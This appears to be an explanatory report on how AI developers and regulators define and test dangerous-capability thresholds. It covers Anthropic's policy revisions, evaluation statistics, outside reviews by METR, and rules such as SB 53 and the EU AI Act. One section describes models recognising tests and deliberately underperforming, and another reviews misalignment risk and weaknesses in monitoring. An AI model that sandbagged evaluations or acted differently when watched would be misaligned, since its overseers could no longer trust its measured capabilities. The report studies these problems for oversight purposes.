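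In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it amended the filing twice in the following weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 2 November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The policy allows this because the test covers progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

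Crossing the threshold required outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves important information out of the public version, but it did not require Anthropic to stop.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026)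 reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

The delay is evidence that some unilateral pauses are possible despite competition. It does not replace the old commitment, because Anthropic chose the length and conditions itself and can end the delay when it likes. Amodei presented it as a proactive step rather than a consequence of the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

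### Did the companies move the goalposts?

Critics of these revisions say companies move a threshold when their models get close to it. The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what to measure. Each explanation fits some of the changes.

The reply is most convincing for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. All three companies began with a threshold for this ability, and all three dropped or demoted it between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic says it chose the ability in 2023 to have "some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were, and its original policy tested for it with placeholder tasks. The best models of late 2024 still failed at most software projects that take a skilled person several hours, so no product release depended on changing the threshold. However,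 the companies did not replace it with a higher replication threshold. Anthropic and DeepMind now deal with the danger mainly through their rules on misalignment.

The companies' handling of the weapons thresholds also counts in their favour. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold, because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies could have rewritten "significantly" or "meaningful" in their thresholds, but they applied the safeguards instead. However, these safeguards were affordable, since a company can run classifiers and still sell the model.

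Anthropic's change to its threshold for entry-level research is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold for one that required the replacement of the whole research staff or a dramatic acceleration. Difficulty in telling whether a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason to write a clearer one, but not a much higher one. Anthropic did keep the safeguard attached to the old threshold, a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It now makes that case under a separate threshold for misalignment, which applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible.

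Anthropic admitted that the higher threshold, too, "has proven difficult to operationalize", and reworded it in April and again in July 2026. The July wording settled an ambiguity about cases where AI doubles the speed of research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, halves it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that such cases should not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold was about runaway improvement.

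The cut-off date for the company's next risk report fell a week after that revision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it "plausible" that the models of that date had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they had. The disagreement shows how much room for interpretation the wording still leaves, but Anthropic's own announcement in November counts against the suspicion that it had raised the threshold to avoid ever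 crossing it.

The end of the pause commitment was a different kind of change, a retreat, and the reply about measurement does not apply to it. Anthropic changed what it would do about the dangerous abilities because it expected the drawbacks of the old promise to be too great while others made no such promise. It said so openly, and its argument may be right, but it had not learned that the abilities were harmless or that it had described them badly.

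### What the policies share and what the law requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The elements it finds are:

- capability thresholds at which severe risk would call for new protections;
- security for model weights;
- safeguards on deployed models;
- conditions for halting deployment, and for halting development;
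- testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities, at stated times;
- ways of holding the company to account, and a procedure for updating the policy.

METR made the comparison while version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included a commitment to pause, was still in force, so the conditions for halting development are now weaker than those in the list.

Such policies began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires one from developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds. The policy must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must publish the policy, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The state can seek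 up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, and even raise them, as long as they explain why. It is stricter about the harm those thresholds should address. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic addresses the California definition in a separate document.

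The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. A signatory must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. For each major risk, the framework must define tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must log how and why it changes the framework. It also agrees to proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, which restores something like a conditional pause, although the company still writes the criteria.

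OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in May 2026 by publishing a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. The new document's contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the European code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary policy in April 2025, but its document for regulators includes the closely related risk of harmful manipulation.

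The code also requires the tiers to be measurable, so a company that words a tier as "significantly help" must also say which test results would count as significant.

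## Turning a worded threshold into a test

Evaluators take six steps to turn a phrase such as "significantly help" into a decision about a particular model. The table shows each step for the threshold on helping amateurs make biological weapons.

| Step | In the biological weapons case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A science graduate without laboratory experience tries to make a known agent | The evaluators imagine the wrong attacker or miss an easier route |
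| Tasks | Questions about failed experiments, a written plan, harmless practice work in a real laboratory | The tasks are easy to grade but only loosely related to the scenario |
| Elicitation | The model works without its safeguards, with tools, careful instructions and several attempts | A determined user later gets more out of the model than the evaluators did |
| Score | The share of questions the model answers correctly, or experts' marks for a plan | Luck, or graders who disagree |
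| Cut-off | For instance, the average score of human experts | Nobody knows which score corresponds to "significantly" |
| Judgement | Company staff weigh the scores, the doubts and the testers' impressions | The people who decide also want to release the model |

The scenario determines which tasks are worth setting. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that talks with biosecurity experts suggested that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. A model would contribute mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. Asking a model for the chemical formula of sarin therefore measures very little, since anyone can look that up. Asking it why a laboratory procedure failed comes closer to testing the help an amateur would need.

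SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test of that second kind, with questions about problems in virology laboratories. Its human baseline comes from scientists who answered questions in their own specialities. Claude went from below that baseline to comfortably above it within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). But the threshold concerns what an amateur can do with the model's help, and no one has worked out what score on a written test would show that a model can help an amateur succeed.

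### Below the line, above it, or undetermined

Suppose evaluators choose a task, set the cut-off at a 20 percent success rate, and let the model try 30 times. The model fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the success rate were above 9.5 percent, 30 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 9.5 percent, but they cannot say that it is zero.

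The next table applies the same reasoning to other results. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence on its own.

| Successes in 30 attempts | Bound on the true rate | Compared with a 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 9.5% | Below the line |
| 3 | Above 2.8% and below 23.9% | Undetermined |
| 12 | Above about 25% | Above the line |

A model that succeeds in three of 30 attempts scores 10 percent, half the 20 percent cut-off, but the evaluators still can't rule out that its true success rate is above the cut-off. More attempts narrow the range, but slowly. To get the upper bound below 1 percent, they need about 300 attempts with no successes. A low rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who can try ten times at a true rate of 9.5 percent has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

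These bounds account only for chance. Suppose a model succeeds 2 percent of the time with the evaluators' instructions, but 40 percent of the time when a patient user splits the problem into parts and lets the model check its own work. The evaluators would have a better than even chance of seeing thirty failures in thirty attempts. The 9.5 percent bound would be correct for their method but far too low for the patient user's. Running the same weak test 300 times would make the bound more precise without correcting that error.

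Unrepresentative tasks cause the same problem. Thirty attempts at one puzzle give a bound only for that puzzle, and even thirty different puzzles give a bound only for puzzles of that kind, which may be the kind a computer can grade. A weapons programme includes work that is slow, messy and hard to grade, and the bound doesn't apply to that work.

In principle, one well-documented success shows that a model can do something. With weapons, though, nobody is allowed to run the real task, so evaluators use stand-in tasks. A model that fails at an easy and necessary part of the work probably can't help with the whole. If it passes, evaluators learn only that this part wouldn't stop it. These tests are therefore much better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it, and for many models they do neither. What a company does with those models depends on who has the burden of proof.

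### The activations of 2025

Anthropic's policy required the company to apply the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. In February 2025, Anthropic determined that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sufficiently far below the threshold, though it noted some improvement on stand-in tasks for biological weapons.

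Anthropic could not do the same for Claude Opus 4 in May. Opus 4 was clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold, so the tests could still be used to distinguish between the two models. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 alone. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company kept the option of removing the protections if further testing cleared the model.

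Part of the evidence came from controlled trials of uplift, meaning how much the model improves what people can do. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model.

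Such a trial is closer to the threshold than a quiz, because people have to turn the model's answers into something usable. But the trial still ends with a document, and a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company had tried to measure practical skill in 2024 with a small experiment on basic laboratory procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, which left Claude little room to make a difference.

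The experiment also had only eight participants, hardly enough to confirm or rule out uplift. Suppose four had Claude and four did not, and three people succeeded, all of them with Claude. If the model made no difference, all three successes would fall in that group one time in fourteen, or about 7 percent of the time, so even this result would miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

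OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and how it was tested, says the company treated the release as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

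One of the scores came from a set of ten hard biology questions. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. If the ten questions are a random sample of the problems that matter, four correct answers are consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent. That range includes o3's 15 percent, so the result could justify concern but could not settle the matter.

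The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the decision, and its *Risky Business* lists rating a model High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy. The approach also gives a company a reason to run better tests, because safeguards apply until it has ruled a capability out, and a vague result leaves them in place. If safeguards applied only after someone had proved the danger, the company would do best by testing less thoroughly.

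The precautionary rule also has weaknesses. A company can still wrongly rule out a capability by testing with poor instructions, because a low score exempts the model. Readers also learn little about a model from a precautionary rating. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning version the same rating the following month, in almost the same words, according to that model's system card. From then on, the rating meant that OpenAI no longer had enough confidence in its tests to rule the capability out, and readers could not use it to tell one new model from the next.

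Anthropic has since gone further than "cannot rule out". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. The uncertainty now concerns the higher threshold, which is about replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of that threshold.

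### How tests wear out

A test separates models only while some of them fail it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a very hard set of questions across many academic subjects, and the best model tested scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The use of tools means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone could not explain a gain of 66 points in 22 months. A rule that treated 50 percent as a sign of exceptional ability would have covered no model at first and the leading ones less than two years later.

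The exam's makers also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent in October 2026. Refining a test is good practice, because mistakes in the answer key limit how high even a perfect model can score. But scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, so a policy that named the exam would have to specify the version.

Scores bunch together near the top of any test. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and a much better one solves 49, the one-task difference could easily be luck. Developers can also push scores to the top without any general progress, by training models on the test's questions or on close imitations of them.

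This has already happened to Anthropic's tests for automated research, a dangerous capability. The tests were supposed to show whether a model could do the work of the company's own researchers. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" and no longer captured improvements. A high score does not prove that a model can replace a research team, since the tasks are much smaller than a research programme. But because there were no longer any low scores, Anthropic could not use the tests to show that a model was unable to replace one.

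The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, but this gets more expensive as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators usually gauge a task's difficulty by having people attempt it. For 50 tasks that each take an expert a month, with three experts attempting each one, that would require 150 months of expert work, or more than twelve years, and the next generation of models may be out before the experts finish.

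Test results can also mislead when a model recognises a test. Training data contains many descriptions of evaluations, and test tasks often look artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse than it can. Either would undermine a finding that the model is below the threshold. The calculation for 30 failures assumes that each failure reflects what the model can do, so extra trials do not help if the model deliberately underperforms in all of them.

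Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary work, inspect a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train it on the task to see whether its performance improves sharply. None of these methods is conclusive. METR (2026) warned in a March review that recognition of tests may have weakened the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

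### Deciding on automated research

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its task-based tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it based its decision mainly on a survey of the opinions of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were framed poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters when each person is 6 percent of the sample. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer.

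METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Such evidence comes too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model.

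Anthropic's later system cards rely heavily on comparing its models directly with its researchers. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview still has task-based tests and a staff survey, and Anthropic added examples of where the model fell short of its research scientists and engineers. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and "not close to substituting" for its staff. It put Mythos 5.1 "well below" its researchers and engineers.

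Examples of failure are more informative than yes-or-no survey answers, because a reader can judge how serious the failures are. But the company chooses the examples, and a model may fail at one thing while replacing most of a researcher's other work. Comparing a new model with an old one saves effort but carries over any mistake in assessing the old one, so if Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5, it would have underestimated Opus 5 as well.

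These comparisons bear on the first part of the threshold, replacing the research staff. The second part, a doubling in the pace of progress, depends on how fast research is moving, which no test of a single model can measure. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

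The estimate is 1.5 percent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that accurately. If the estimate is off by even 5 percent in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.87 to 2.07. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit the estimate, but only "less than two" sounds like a finding that the company had not reached its threshold.

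### How far an outsider can check

METR's October 2026 review covered another part of the August report, on the danger that models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

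Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples in only the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

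A reader of the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and could not have discovered the mistake. The reviewers could discover it because Anthropic showed them more, though they were still judging the company's account of its own models. Their main reason for agreeing, that the models are too weak to do great harm, also depends on capability measurements, and it gets harder to support as tests saturate.

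Anthropic gave METR much wider access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could question researchers about them, according to Brinsa. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decide which evidence METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

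That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up research would increase the danger the threshold addresses. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little means of checking it. METR had wider access and still had to interpret the evidence. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

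The reviews also took time. The August report covered models as of 15 July. METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. Outside review on this schedule can correct a company's methods for the next report, but it can't stop a release based on a mistaken judgement.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because auditors need a claim they can confirm or refute, and companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. The field cannot develop standards if each judgement stays private. The October review supports this argument, because METR could say that Anthropic's case was inadequate but had no agreed standard for what an adequate one would contain.

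### Fixed scores or expert judgement

With a fixed score, everyone knows in advance what result will trigger the safeguards. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, and two companies with the same result face the same duty. It is also harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless. Otherwise a threshold binds a company only when the company already agrees with it.

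A fixed score depends on a particular test, and every test in this field measures capability only indirectly and becomes outdated. If a threshold had been set at expert level on SecureBio's virology questions, Claude would have exceeded it within a year, whether or not amateurs could do anything with the answers. Publishing a threshold also lets developers train models to score above or below it. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is safer or because its training taught it to game them.

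Expert judgement can take in evidence that nobody thought to score. The outside testers who found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively different had noticed something that a list of percentages might not have shown. Experts can also discount a result that came from a trick or a faulty task. But their judgements are hard to check, and experts inside a company are rarely disinterested. They can use the same estimate of 1.97 to state that the company is below the threshold or to warn that it has probably reached it.

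Fixed tests and judgement are useful at different stages. While models still fail at necessary parts of a dangerous task, a fixed test is the better basis for exempting them from safeguards, provided the evaluators have tried hard to elicit the models' abilities. Judgement can still justify adding safeguards when scores look low but experienced testers are worried. Once the leading models pass, the fixed test no longer helps, and someone has to judge mixed evidence. The sensible default then is to apply the safeguards unless the developer can show that the model doesn't need them, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

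That default was affordable for biology because Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs. The precautions for automated research, such as security against state hackers or slowing the research itself, cost far more. A company that would accept a classifier on doubtful evidence therefore has much stronger reasons to dispute an estimate of 1.97.

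## Fixed, relative and baseline-dependent thresholds

A fixed threshold names a level of ability, such as being able to coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, and stays the same regardless of what other systems can do. A relative threshold compares a system with its rivals, as in "the most advanced models". A baseline-dependent threshold is defined by improvement over a starting point, such as the previous release or the tools people had in a given year. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, which nobody can recognise without first settling what the normal pace is.

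On the day legislators write a rule, all three may pick out the same models. They diverge as the field advances.

### A ratchet, and a line that everything crosses

Suppose a company's current model has had a full safety review and scores 100 on some measure of ability. Each new release scores 20 percent higher than the last, and a rival stays 10 percent ahead. The table shows which releases would set off each of four possible triggers.

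| Release | Score | Scores 150 or more | Matches the best rival | 50% better than the last release | 50% better than the last reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | 144 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | 173 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 207 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | 249 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | 299 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Six releases, each 20 percent better than the last, triple the model's ability (1.2^6 ≈ 3), but the trigger that compares each release with the previous one never applies. If each release were 49 percent better, six of them would multiply ability almost elevenfold, and the trigger still wouldn't apply. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to evade the rule, since frequent small updates are normal in software.

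Comparing each release with the last *reviewed* model fixes this, because small gains then add up. The trigger applies at the third release, since ln(1.5) / ln(1.2) ≈ 2.2.

A percentage gain also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and capability indices such as Epoch AI's do not have one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its reasoning model o3, a gain of 17 percent. If the index's zero were 100 points higher, the scores would be 27 and 49, a gain of 81 percent. A rule that uses such an index should state the gain in points.

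Fixed thresholds avoid the ratchet but have the opposite problem, because they cover more developers as training costs fall. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model that just reaches a fixed level of ability, and the cost falls threefold each year. The cost would be about $3.7 million after three years and $400,000 after five, so a rule that once applied only to a few giant companies would also apply to university laboratories and small start-ups.

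The capability test in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 set a fixed threshold, although it was worded as a comparison with other models. The benchmark was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts, and the date fixed the level of capability required. No model is known to have used that much computation before 2025, so regulators would have had to guess how well a 2024 model of that size would have performed.

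A threshold that every cheap model crosses can suit some duties but not others. The hundredth model that can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent is as dangerous as the first, so a duty to block such requests should apply to all hundred. But they can't all be required to undergo inspection each year if the inspecting office can examine only twenty models in that time.

### The best model of the day

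The EU's AI Act uses a relative definition. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, the definition would exclude a model slightly behind the most advanced ones, even if it was much stronger than anything released a year earlier. It would also always cover at least one model, even if the best models were harmless.

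The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which covers most of the models just behind the most advanced ones. This number stays fixed until the Commission amends it, but the standard in the definition rises as the best models improve. More and more models will therefore exceed the number without being close to the best. Their providers can ask for an exemption on that ground, and their case gets stronger each time a rival releases a better model.

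The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tied its threshold for closed AI models to the progress of open ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that the risks of theft and diversion might be greatest at the "constantly advancing frontier" of AI, and it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control left out open models, whose weights are freely available to the public. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says this would let the threshold "float upwards".

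If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure could have been exported without a licence. A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can download something as good, which is the same reasoning as for foreign availability in the computer controls of the 1990s. The exemption had no effect at first because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest well-known open-weight model, was trained with well under 10^26 operations.

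The exemption had two weaknesses. First, it compared models by computation, although the argument for it was about ability. DeepSeek's V3 competed with the best American models on less than a tenth of Llama's computation, so it gave foreign buyers a strong alternative without raising the threshold. A mediocre, inefficient model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations might have raised it substantially. Second, any developer in the world could loosen the American control by publishing a large enough model, without any official approving the change. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, so nobody saw the floating threshold in use.

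### Uplift over what?

Uplift depends on what people could do without the model, and the excerpts from company policies that METR collected show that the companies choose different baselines:

- OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", the last full year before ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI.
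- Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.
- Microsoft rates a model's weapons risk as low if it only repeats information that is already public.

Suppose 10 percent of amateurs can complete a difficult practice task with the internet alone, 40 percent with a model already on sale, and 50 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points over the internet but only 10 over the existing model. Whether it crosses a 25-point threshold therefore depends on the baseline.

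OpenAI's baseline stays in 2021, so it behaves like a fixed threshold. Uplift grows with each generation of models, and eventually every competent model exceeds the threshold. A baseline that includes the latest models behaves like the ratchet, because uplift is then only each generation's improvement over the one before. Google DeepMind's baseline leaves out AI but apparently allows for improvements in everything else. If laboratory equipment gets easier for amateurs to use, more of them will succeed without AI, and the measured uplift could shrink.

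Meta's test of whether a model uniquely enables a threat scenario is the hardest to classify. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the test as a way to handle models with both good and bad uses by focusing on lasting threat scenarios. But if two companies' models can both enable a scenario, arguably neither does so uniquely. The first company to release would then cross the threshold and the second would not.

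Evaluators may also have trouble reproducing an old baseline. They can bar a control group from using chatbots, but search engines now show AI summaries, and the web contains scientific papers and AI-written guides that did not exist in 2021. Participants may also have learned from AI models before the study. All of this helps the control group and makes the new model's uplift look smaller than it would against the tools available in 2021.

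### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a world that already contains other models. Those who want rules to depend on it argue that if anyone can download a model that gives dangerous help, a classifier on an equally capable hosted model stops few determined attackers and still blocks some honest biologists. The company could instead spend that effort on dangers that no released model yet poses. Strict rules for careful companies may even make matters worse by driving customers to careless ones.

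Opponents can reply that small increases add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year, and five companies in turn release models that each raise it by 0.2 percentage points. If a company has to act only when its model raises the chance by at least 0.5 percentage points, none of them has to act, and the chance doubles to 2 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its own model added less than the threshold. The rule also gives a company a reason to wait until a careless rival has gone first, since the rival's release becomes part of the baseline.

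OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a limited version of the marginal argument. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

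This clause lets OpenAI change its safeguards but not the capability threshold. That is better than redefining the danger, because readers can still see that the model is dangerous. But the conditions allow much weaker safeguards. If a rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The test of overall risk also starts from a level that the rival's release has already raised.

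The EU's code of practice applies a similar comparison to safety testing. A signatory can skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, though the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. This exemption avoids repeating expensive tests on near-copies, and it is safe as long as the reference model has itself had the full tests. If each near-copy could serve as the reference for the next, the minor increases would compound as in the table above.

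The marginal argument is much stronger for open weights than for hosted models. Nobody can recall published weights, so the risk they add is permanent and other developers can reasonably treat it as part of the baseline. A company can repair or withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it shut off two models for everyone. But if rivals have lowered their safeguards in the meantime, withdrawing the model no longer brings the risk back down. The argument also applies only to misuse. If a company's own model might sabotage its research, a competitor having the same problem does not reduce that risk.

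### What would "much stronger" be measured against?

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 depends heavily on a comparison. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. The passage, quoted in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), does not specify what the capabilities must be greater than, and there are at least four possible baselines.

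| Much stronger than | Who has to wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model | A company that makes one large jump | Many small steps avoid the wait |
| The company's last model that served a wait | A company whose gains have added up | Someone must compare models several generations apart |
| The best model any company has released | Only a company well ahead of the rest | A follower can make a huge jump without waiting |
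| A fixed level of ability | Every company above that level, for every new model | A trivial update waits as long as a breakthrough |

The second candidate better fits the purpose of the wait. Amodei wants to stop a company's models from improving their successors faster than people can follow. That danger depends on how far the company's own research tools have advanced, not on whether a competitor is ahead. However, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would still require comparing them with competitors.

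Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) presents the short period as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. The wait also has a different trigger, which is each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). This wording omits "significantly", so small advances count. But if "the frontier" means the whole industry's, a model that greatly improved on Anthropic's last one but was still behind OpenAI's would not trigger the wait.

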